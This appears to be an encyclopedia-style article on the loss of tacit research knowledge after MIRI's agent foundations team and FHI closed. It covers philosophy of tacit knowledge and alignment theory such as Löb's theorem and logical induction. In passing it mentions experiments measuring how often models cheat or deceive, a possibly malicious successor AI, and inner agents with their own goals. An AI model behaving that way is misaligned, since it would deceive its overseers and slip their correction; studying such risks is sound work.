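# Loss of tacit knowledge when conceptual alignment research groups disband

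## Background: conceptual alignment research and tacit knowledge

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Conceptual alignment research tries to define and frame that problem, using argument and mathematics more than experiment. Small groups do most of it. Two of the best-known groups closed in 2024: the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford.

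The members of such a group know things that never reach their papers, such as why they posed a question one way and not another, which approaches they tried and dropped, and how to recognize a promising idea before anyone has worked it out. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, which people use but have not, and sometimes cannot, put into words. When a group breaks up, some of this knowledge is lost. How much others can recover depends largely on why it was not written down.

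### What makes alignment research conceptual

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust a system until it scores well on some signal, such as the approval of human raters. The resulting system may pursue something other than what the raters intended, such as their approval rather than correct answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, says the difficulty lies in understanding or controlling what such systems are "trying" to do.

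Much AI alignment research looks like ordinary science. Researchers train a model, measure how often it cheats or deceives, change something and measure again. Conceptual work can't be checked this way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people check it. Some work is judged by a number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and succeeds if the number improves. Work in physics or biology requires more interpretation, but experiments and formal methods keep correcting it. In the remaining work, people think, argue and come to a view, without a later result that shows whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism. Within alignment, this category includes criticism of methods that nobody can test yet, attempts to make vague concepts precise, and overall strategies for safety. Some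 ideas about deception and oversight started as pure argument but became testable as AI systems improved.

One reader objected that ordinary science also involves a lot of conceptual work. The reader had found two conflicting figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, about one millisecond and about ten, and suspected that one of the experiments had measured something else. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers, so somebody had to notice the hidden assumption. Carlsmith agreed that science requires this kind of thinking but kept the definition, which depends on the tools available for checking a claim. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because predictions and mathematics could test it.

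A strict reading of that definition would exclude some of MIRI's work, because its researchers proved theorems and any competent mathematician can check a proof. But nobody can check in the same way whether a theorem's definitions are the right ones, that is, whether the mathematical object called an "agent" has much to do with the AI systems people will build. The broader definition, which covers work that relies more on argument and mathematics than on experiment, includes this research.

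### A small field without an agreed test

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts 620 full-time staff at technical AI safety organisations. The active groups it labels "agent foundations", the most mathematical branch of conceptual work, have eight staff in total: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. Eight is certainly too low, though probably not by much, because the count leaves out independent researchers and puts some theorists, such as the four at ARC, in other categories. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the field agenda by agenda, also lists eight names under agent foundations, and lists only Abram Demski under one closely related agenda.

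Conceptual alignment research has become a minority pursuit. According to adamShimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), MIRI was nearly the whole field in 2014. By 2021, experimental work had far overtaken conceptual work in people, publications and prestige. Universities teach the skills that experiments need, and machine-learning conferences publish the results. Those conferences almost never took conceptual papers, and most newcomers entered the field by reading the Alignment Forum, its online discussion site, until they could work out what was going on. Conceptual researchers therefore had little pressure from referees or a syllabus to write for strangers. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *PSA* said theoretical alignment was in a slump because developers had built powerful language models by trial and error, without any deep theory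 of intelligence.

The work is also slow. In a written dialogue about the state of the field, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and mattmacdermott discuss what Gietelink Oldenziel calls "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over long periods. Outsiders can see little of what these groups know. A group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, so it has no answer to publish, even though it knows much that a newcomer would need years to find out. Gietelink Oldenziel adds that many people who claim such expertise do not have it, and that outsiders struggle to tell who does.

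They struggle because there is no agreed test. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay contrasted this with biology, where people with good judgment may reach the right answer early, from hints, and can then gather enough evidence that everyone else has to concede. Philosophy lacks that second step, so bad ideas persist and good judgment doesn't spread beyond the people who already have it.

Conceptual alignment researchers do much of their checking in conversation rather than by experiment. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes the daily work of a researcher in the field as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. Beliefs about how the ideas might one day apply to real systems guide the choice of mathematics. Altair has never felt the need to run an experiment. The nearest equivalents are searching for earlier papers and "sanity-checking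 my thoughts by talking to other researchers".

An anonymous critic replied that this is exactly what is wrong with the field. The critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures something real, many similar-looking ones do not, and a researcher who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot tell which kind they have. Another commenter, aysja, answered with cases where thought came first, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic responded that these ideas earned their standing only after observation had tested and corrected them. That seems right for relativity but less obviously right for Turing's definition of computation, which Altair takes as the closest model for agent foundations. If the critic is right, some of the judgment lost when a group disbands was never worth much, and nobody had a way to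 know.

### Agent foundations and the question of successors

Agent foundations is the branch of conceptual alignment research that seeks mathematical accounts of goal-directed agents. Researchers developed it mainly at MIRI from about 2013, drawing on logic and decision theory. Ammann and colleagues now use the name more widely, for conceptual and formal work on agency and intelligent behaviour.

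One question in conceptual alignment research is whether a system that can modify itself will keep its goals. Suppose an AI system is considering replacing itself with a more capable version. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, since a successor that predictable would hardly be more capable. It therefore needs a general reason to expect that the successor's decisions will be acceptable.

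In the simplest formal model, the original agent and its successor each take an action only after proving it safe in some formal system T that includes arithmetic. To approve a successor that also uses T, the original must prove in T, for every action, that if T proves the action is safe, then the action is safe. Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that whenever T proves a statement of this form, T also proves the part after "then" (if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ, where □φ means that T proves φ). T would therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. An agent whose T avoids this can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, so each generation must be weaker than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this obstacle at MIRI in 2013.

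A reader who knows some logic can follow that argument from the page, but it is harder to see why anyone worried about AI should study agents that act only on proofs, when no real system works like that. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the reason in 2021, in the comments under adamShimi's essay. He explained that MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one might align a very capable AI, had immediately run into "dumb issues with self-reference and counterfactuals and stuff", and wanted to resolve them. They had not picked the problem for its philosophical importance. They took their confusion about such basics as a sign that they were in no position to find good designs, much as someone unsure whether chess is computable is badly placed to design a chess program. Bensinger conceded that MIRI had done "a terrible job of articulating this". Until then, adamShimi, who worked in the same field,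 had thought the programme was more about building a perfectly rational AI than an aligned one.

### Ryle and Polanyi

The idea that people know things they have not stated has two main sources in twentieth-century philosophy. Gilbert Ryle, in a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He argued that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a rule first, because consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and so would require consulting a further rule, and so on without end. A child can learn chess by watching others play, without ever hearing the rules, and another who can recite the rules may still not know how to play.

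Ryle applied this to reasoning too. A pupil may accept the premises of an argument but fail to see that the conclusion follows, and giving the pupil the rule of inference as another premise does not help. So even research that consists entirely of reasoning may depend on skill that its papers omit.

Michael Polanyi was a chemist before he wrote about tacit knowledge. According to Dennis's *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), he feared that governments would try to plan science, and he used tacit knowledge to argue against it, since officials cannot direct research if only those who have done it have the knowledge it depends on. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) explains the physics of cycling. A rider who starts to tip steers into a curve, and for a given angle of tilt the sharpness of the curve should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning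 it does not teach anyone to ride. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) puts the idea in its best-known form, "we can know more than we can tell", and gives the example of recognising a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. The same book applies the idea to discovery. Polanyi argued that seeing that a problem is good means sensing an answer not yet found, and that if all knowledge were explicit, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. This argument matters more than the cycling and face examples for a group whose main work is choosing and framing problems.

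Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is what people can formulate in words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy by impersonal means such as documents. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". For research groups, it helps to count knowledge as explicit only if a stranger can use the written version without meeting the people who wrote it. By that standard, a published proof may be explicit even though the reason for wanting it is still tacit.

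The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge also moves over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into machines that people could learn to use with ordinary training. Many laboratories kept using the method during that change. A theory group with eight members and no customers cannot count on its methods staying in use that widely.

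### Collins's three kinds

MacKenzie and Spinardi's parenthetical phrase "and perhaps cannot be" covers very different situations. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divides them into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could tell but has not told. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or do not realise what the other person needs to hear. A cook who has spent years adjusting for an oven that runs hot may forget to mention this when writing out a recipe.

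Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science could in principle put this knowledge into words, but that riders can't balance by following written rules because of how human bodies and brains happen to work. On the Moon, where a bicycle would topple slowly, a rider might be able to balance by following Polanyi's rule.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals have it only by taking part in that society. For example, speakers follow the rules of their language and change them together, but mostly cannot state them. Riding a bicycle in traffic also requires collective tacit knowledge, since a rider must know what other road users in that place expect. Collins also gives the example of baking. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from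 the ideal and still be acceptable, because the people who eat bread hold that standard collectively. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins sees the individual as a kind of parasite on this shared knowledge. Collins leaves open whether anyone will ever make it explicit, but claims that no series of small steps from present science leads there.

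A theory group can have relational knowledge, and probably has a lot of it. The origin of MIRI's questions is a clear example, since Bensinger explained it in a few paragraphs once somebody asked. Theorists have little somatic knowledge in the literal sense, because they have no apparatus to handle. The nearest thing is trained recognition, such as the feeling that a definition will fail before one can say where, which is closer to Polanyi's example of recognizing a face than to his example of riding a bicycle. It is less clear whether a group can have collective knowledge, since Collins's examples involve whole societies and it is a stretch to treat eight colleagues as one. But a group that has argued for ten years about what would count as an answer does have a standard, which its members learned by arguing.

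### What could be recovered, and from whom

The kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and Collins notes that they feel the same to the person who encounters them, because each is learned by spending time with someone who has it. A newcomer or former member therefore cannot easily tell which parts a good interview would bring out, although the difference matters a great deal once the group has disbanded.

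Some knowledge in conceptual alignment research is missing from the record only because nobody wrote it down, and this is often true of the reasons for dropping an approach. The 2023 edition of Arb Research's review, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, said that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". The researchers who abandoned those approaches could supply much of that in an afternoon, as long as they still remember it and someone knows to ask.

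Other knowledge is hard to write down, even for a willing author with plenty of time. A researcher who can tell a promising idea from a hopeless one may give accurate reasons that still don't enable a reader to do the same. Worked examples and practice with feedback help. This knowledge can outlast the group if its former members keep doing research and take on students, but a document alone will not pass it on.

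Some knowledge exists only while the group keeps working together, such as its shared standard for a good answer and the habits by which one member's guess prompts another's objection. Each member leaves with part of this knowledge. If they all stop working with one another, interviewing them separately will produce descriptions of how they used to work, but a new group that wants the same ability will have to develop its own.

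## How theory groups end and where their members go

MIRI's agent foundations team gradually lost its central role. Mathematical theory was MIRI's main work from 2013, but in 2017 the institute moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, much of which it kept private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". The agent foundations researchers carried on at a smaller scale while their leaders looked for a better plan.

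MIRI announced that plan in January 2024. Its leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment before somebody built AI smarter than humans. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI therefore planned to put policy and communications ahead of research, and to press governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart reported that Malo Bourgon had become chief executive as part of the change, and that Soares had become president.

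Under the January plan, theory was to continue and the research team was to grow. But on 14 June MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they had become "increasingly pessimistic" that its work would produce significant results in time.

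The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives donations and handles administration for a project that has no charity of its own. Sponsorship would have kept the researchers together, supported by donations earmarked for the group, without requiring Soares and Yudkowsky to believe in their work. MIRI did not explain in its newsletter why the leadership rejected this option, writing only that parting "made the most sense".

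Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. But it was hiring for communications and policy, and didn't know how many earlier donors would support the new strategy.

Outsiders tried to find the team another home. One commented under MIRI's newsletter that they had written an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the researchers. The commenter now thought the researchers would do better with their own budget and agenda than "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". After a few weeks, the search for a fiscal sponsor had gone well enough that most of the individuals would probably have one. But the team had not agreed on a leader or a research agenda, so the likely short-term answer was an umbrella organisation for people working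 separately. Another commenter thought this was right and that trying to make everyone agree on an agenda would be a mistake, and the first mostly agreed. So even the people trying to help were mainly trying to save the researchers' careers rather than the team.

Abram Demski described what this was like from the inside in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted on 8 August 2024, when he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Talks about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant and job applications, so the closure was disrupting research for months before the team left. He had no funding yet and had opened an account for small monthly donations. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to make a salary.

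### Where the members went

Demski continued his research. In January 2026, he reported in *Understanding Trust project update* that grants and donations had funded his work in 2025 and would fund it in 2026, and that he was raising money for 2027. He mentors newcomers at the training programme MATS, whose page *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, an organisation that also runs an alignment seminar.

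Demski's main question is still when an agent can trust its own successors, the question behind the obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013. His paper *Understanding Trust*, drafted in 2024, treats self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects the agent knows and can count on. His next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops that assumption and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is closer to how a physical machine works, since it might damage its own hardware while doing something else. Demski calls the change an incremental improvement.

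More recently, Demski has put less effort into perfecting decision theory and more into a model that is somewhat closer to what happens at AI companies. According to his second MATS mentoring page, also titled *Abram Demski*, the model uses logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which simulated traders buy and sell bets on the statements. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In Demski's model, one inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for progress by AI, and the question is when one should trust the other.

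Sam Eisenstat, another former member, has developed a theory of concepts called condensation. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how briefly a body of information can be encoded when all of it must be included. Condensation also aims to save space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces so that someone with a typical question needs to look at only a few. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) applied related ideas to the observation that different neural networks learn representations that partly match one another and human concepts. His model uses latent variables, which are quantities inferred from observations, and distinguishes them by which observed variables they contribute to.

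At least one working relationship outlasted the team. Demski and Eisenstat still exchange ideas, and their exchanges still affect which problems Demski works on. Demski reviewed Eisenstat's theory in *Condensation* in November 2025, and a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, came out of conversations between them. By January 2026, Demski's hopes of defining concepts such as agency and alignment rested mostly on that theory.

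Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined MIRI in June 2017, having already collaborated on logical induction (Foresight Institute, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*). He stayed seven years, until about the time the team closed. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to work out how to make AI safe. He then left the research and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human germline engineering. The podcast Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) presents this as a way to produce people who might solve alignment. That is still his goal, and his reasoning is close to that of Soares and Yudkowsky, who both think humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

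There is less evidence about Garrabrant. In the discussion under Altair's 2025 essay, one researcher still named him and Demski among people who work on agent foundations, but a colleague's passing remark is weaker evidence than a recent paper or talk would be.

People who were never on the team do a good share of the research that continues. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the small group CORAL, published the first part of a paper on sequence prediction in April 2026. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer, took up agent foundations around 2024 and now mentors newcomers. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo described donations to several people chosen for the research discussions they had together, and was more willing to support conferences on agent foundations than conferences in general. Four mentees joined Demski's project in spring 2025, two became co-authors, and the weekly meetings continued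 after the project ended. That leaves a few active researchers and a few students, with no institute of MIRI's size to support them.

### Other endings and the damage they do

FHI ended more slowly. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy barred the institute from hiring or raising money. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. A long decline gives people time to prepare, and FHI did publish a final report. But the hiring freeze did damage well before the closure, because for four years FHI could not replace staff who left, and no newcomer could join and learn by working alongside those who remained.

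OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up much faster. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to solve alignment within four years, and disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike had complained that the team struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Superalignment was larger than MIRI's team and did mostly experimental work, so the comparison is imperfect. An experimental team's successors can rerun its code to see whether they get the same result, but there is no such check on whether a theory group's successors have understood why it chose a definition.

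What happens to the knowledge after any of these closures depends mainly on what each member does next. Members who continue separately, as Demski and Eisenstat have, can still explain their old work and use their judgment on new problems, but they lose the constant argument that kept their standards consistent. Some of that discussion can continue by video call. However, each member now also has to raise money, and people with different funders may drift towards different questions.

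Researchers who join another group spread their knowledge to new colleagues, but the new group usually has its own problems to solve. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, another AI company. Evan Hubinger had moved there from MIRI in early 2023. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, Hubinger said the move meant neither an end to theoretical research nor any particular change in beliefs about AI safety. That is plausible for one researcher, but the people who later learn from Hubinger won't necessarily learn why MIRI asked the questions it did. A researcher can instead start a new group and bring the old questions along. Jan Kulveit, a former FHI research fellow, now leads a group in Prague. When the AXRP podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) was recorded, around the time FHI closed, Kulveit was still working on theories of agency, using ideas from neuroscience.

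A researcher who leaves the field can still answer questions. Benson-Tilsen could presumably say why he gave up on a particular approach, and might be franker about it than someone who still depends on grants in the field. But memories fade, and someone who has stopped doing the research no longer practices judging new ideas or trains students. The longer others wait to ask, the more likely they are to hear a tidied version of what happened.

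After a researcher dies, colleagues may remember some of what the researcher told them, but nobody can ask the researcher new questions about past choices. Large fields have some protection because several people usually know each problem well. The agenda that Arb Research lists under Demski's name alone has much less protection.

### Whether the work deserved to continue

MIRI's leaders thought the theory would come too late, though they did not say it was wrong. Replying to comments on the newsletter, Rob Bensinger explained that the leadership did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although Bensinger thought it was better for the work to exist than not.

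One reader asked why MIRI, which wanted governments to pause AI development, did not sponsor alignment work now if researchers will eventually have to solve the problem. The reader argued that a pause is valuable because people can use the extra time, and that even if MIRI hoped genetically enhanced people would finish the job, it should want to hand them as much earlier work as possible. Bensinger answered that MIRI still supported some alignment research and was open to more. Gretta Duleba, who ran MIRI's communications until early 2026, accepted the reader's premise more plainly. She wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI never stopped technical research, because it does not want to halt AI forever and will need a technical solution, though such research is now a much smaller part of its work.

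The two sides agree that a pause would need theory but disagree about whether this is the right theory to have ready. Unwritten knowledge strengthens the reader's case, because if a pause began in ten years, the team's papers would still exist, but the people who knew how to use them might have spent those years on something else.

Some critics think that would be no great loss. The argument resumed in August 2026, when Ngo published a long retrospective of the alignment field on LessWrong. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* discusses this retrospective, in which Ngo praised agent foundations as the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. An early contributor to the field disagreed. This contributor, whose main result MIRI's researchers had credited in a paper on cooperation between programs, saw little connection between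 agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are building, and called it "only" an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy". This criticism is harder to dismiss than an outsider's because it comes from someone who enjoys the work and helped to start it.

Another commenter doubted that a theory of intelligence could be as simple as a theory in physics. If intelligence is complicated enough, the commenter argued, any neat theory will have to assume away most of what matters, and studying human minds would be more useful. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* makes the related criticism that the field sometimes works backwards from abstractions without stating its assumptions, and so builds a "castle in the sky". It proposes stating the assumptions as axioms that others can attack. If the criticism is fair, some of those assumptions existed only in the researchers'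 heads, so a reader of the papers can't defend or reject them.

Ngo replied that people would have said the same about physics before Newton, or about life before Darwin. A subject that nobody understands looks messy whether or not a simple theory exists. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop, because researchers in a hopeless programme could make the same argument for as long as they had funding.

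The defenders' better argument is that hardly anyone has tried. One of them counted only MIRI and a few academics as having come close to a serious attempt at a physics-like theory of intelligence, while enormous effort has gone into improving neural networks. Ngo's figures for grants from Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, support this argument. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. One of its staff justified MIRI's small share partly by saying that agent foundations had not won much support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that those researchers did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously, so their opinion was a poor guide. The figures show how few people worked on the problem, but not that more people would have solved it, and MIRI's theorists worked on it for about eleven years.

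The underlying disagreement is about whose judgment to trust. Ngo expects leading agent foundations researchers to agree that the field, if it succeeds, could produce something as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which ranks actions by the probability-weighted value of their outcomes. Ngo grants that most other people would disagree, but says the specialists can see most clearly what a path to such a theory would look like. That may be right, but the people who stay on a problem for ten years are mostly those who believed in it from the start. Ngo, who dismissed the field for about five years before joining it, is a partial exception.

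MIRI stopped because of a forecast about how much time was left, which did not settle whether the team's ideas could have worked. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* describes the field's goal as so distant that no result seems to bring it closer, but also criticizes the lack of any demonstration that it is impossible: "we simply fail, and abandon the task". Someone who takes up the team's papers after a pause will therefore have to ask the former members, if they are still available, which ideas they would have pursued next.

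## Intuitions and problem framings that papers leave out

The problem of trusting a successor illustrates what a newcomer would have to ask earlier researchers. Researchers have worked on it since 2013, and its main theorems are short enough to check in an afternoon. The framing has changed most over the years, especially which results researchers would accept as a solution. Abram Demski, who still works on the problem, has explained many of these changes, but mostly in forum posts and replies to questions.

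### A theorem and the reasons for wanting it

Löb's theorem stops Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent from approving a successor that reasons in the same system T, because whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", T also proves φ.

One short proof uses Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove φ. It can also prove that T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. So it proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's result only an inconsistent system can do. "Not φ" therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

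If T could prove, for every statement φ, that φ holds whenever T proves it, then T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can prove this only for statements it can already prove, which doesn't help an agent trying to approve a successor before working out what the successor will do.

Dropping the demand for a reason doesn't help either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, pairs the obstacle with the "procrastination paradox". In the paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it simply trusts tomorrow's self to press the button, it has no need to press it today. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

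In late 2024, Demski gave one reason why the agents in the model act on proofs, in a call for collaborators titled *Seeking Collaborators*. Researchers started with formal logic because logicians had developed good tools for self-reference, and probability theory had none. On this account, the theorem-proving agent was not a forecast of how AI would work. Someone who reads it as a forecast may conclude that language models have made the subject obsolete.

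In an old forum discussion of the obstacle, one participant gave a different reason, arguing that a mind that modifies itself a billion times would need extraordinary confidence in each change, which ordinary human reasoning can't supply. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the mind's goals, the chance that the goals survive a billion changes is about e<sup>−1000</sup>, effectively zero. The participant knew of no way to get enough confidence except formally verified proof.

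If researchers chose logic for its tools, the obstacle loses most of its interest once probability theory has equally good ones. But if they chose it for certainty, an agent that only thinks its successor is probably safe doesn't meet their goal. Someone who knows the theorem but not why researchers chose logic can't tell whether switching to probability solves the original problem.

### Results that would have dodged the problem

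Researchers did turn to probability. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Probabilistic agents also had their own problem, because nobody knew how to give them beliefs about themselves without contradiction.

In research for MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a way for agents to reason about themselves and each other as they would about anything else in the world. The agents use what the researchers called reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can't answer such questions about machines that use that same oracle, but a reflective oracle can, because it answers at random wherever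 a definite answer would create a paradox.

Demski does not think a theorem about trust built on reflective oracles would solve the problem, because an agent with a reflective oracle can foresee the result of any computation, including its own future decisions, and it is easy to trust someone when you can foresee everything they will do. The hard case is trusting a successor whose choices you can't predict in detail, which researchers call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to visiting a new city, where you plan the route in advance but not every step, and trust your later self with the rest.

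So a theorem about successors could be correct and hard to prove and still not count. Newcomers need this kind of judgment most and are least likely to find it stated next to a theorem.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) removed the need for oracles. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner without time to compute the digit should put the probability of a 7 at about 10 percent. The paper introduced logical inductors, betting-market reasoners that can do this.

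Logical inductors have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs and avoid the usual paradoxes. In a shorter version from 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their method to have only two, being computable and hard to exploit through bets, and proved that the other ten follow. The eleventh is self-trust, which means expecting one's future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than one's present ones.

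Self-trust is the first property to look at for the successor problem. But the introduction to the 2017 version is about mathematicians' confidence in unproved conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and contains nothing about AI or successors. That suits logicians, who can use the result without caring where it came from, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why an institute worried about AI worked on the digits of π, or what it hoped to do next.

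### How the question grew

*Embedded Agency* is different because its main purpose is to set out a framing. Demski and Garrabrant describe the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. They treat the successor problem and the problem of humans building an AI that serves their goals as cases of "robust delegation". They argue that such an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so building a successor with the same goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals the same over time. They compare both to succession in a royal family.

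They also look at the problem from the successor's side. Someone trying to help a toddler get what it wants may find that the toddler is too confused to want anything consistently, and that the right questions can make it seem to want almost anything. A very capable AI might be in the same position when it tries to help people. In 2013 the question was whether a successor would reliably pursue a known goal. Later it was also unclear what reliable pursuit would mean. They write that a successor might be malicious, and that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

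This is good evidence that a group can write down a framing when it sets out to, but the write-up lost detail. It has only one sentence on the Löbian obstacle, the subject of a whole paper in 2013. Its only comment on the results so far is that they cover limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop looking once an option is good enough. It mentions "plenty of room for improvement" but not where the group would start.

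By late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work on successors who was still pursuing it. He thought forecasts about AI were part of the reason, since the theory was far from yielding practical advice. He also mentioned "many unpublished results and ideas" and said he wanted to get some people up to speed.

When a reader asked in the comments whether the Löbian obstacle really mattered, Demski explained why he had lost interest in the original approach. Results about probability seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought that maximising expected value described how agents behave better than proving each action safe did. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but he hoped to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result, Payor's lemma.

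The same reader suggested that researchers might avoid the theory of full self-improvement by assuming that some top level of the learning system stays fixed. Demski objected that if nobody understands the algorithm that training produces, nobody can rule out that it contains an inner agent with its own views on self-improvement. He added that studying what the system converges to would not help, because interesting systems would take too long to converge. The exchange is only a few paragraphs long, but it could keep a newcomer from working on the same idea for months, or give them a definite claim to attack.

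### Correct theorems that disappoint their authors

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the paper that came out of this work, contains more of this judgment than most papers do. It defines trust as not wanting to change another agent's decisions when given the chance, and applies the definition to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

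In the standard example, a being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. Under most theories of rational choice, you should still refuse once you have seen heads, because paying is then a pure loss. An agent that follows such a theory would want to rewrite itself before the toss, while an updateless agent would have no need to because it already pays.

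Researchers had therefore long expected updateless agents to be stable, but Demski pointed out in *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* that he knew of no theorem showing this. The 2025 paper contains several. The simplest assumes that the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation, and that its reward depends only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then another plan that leads to the same behaviour without it and is worth just as much. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

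The proof takes a few lines, and the paper calls the result "not very satisfying". An agent that settles everything at once has no later self to trust, which is the same fault Demski found with reflective oracles.

Agents that decide about one situation at a time can settle on a worse outcome than they could have had. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, its best choice is also red, so it ends up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. A second theorem assumes that these traps never arise, which the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

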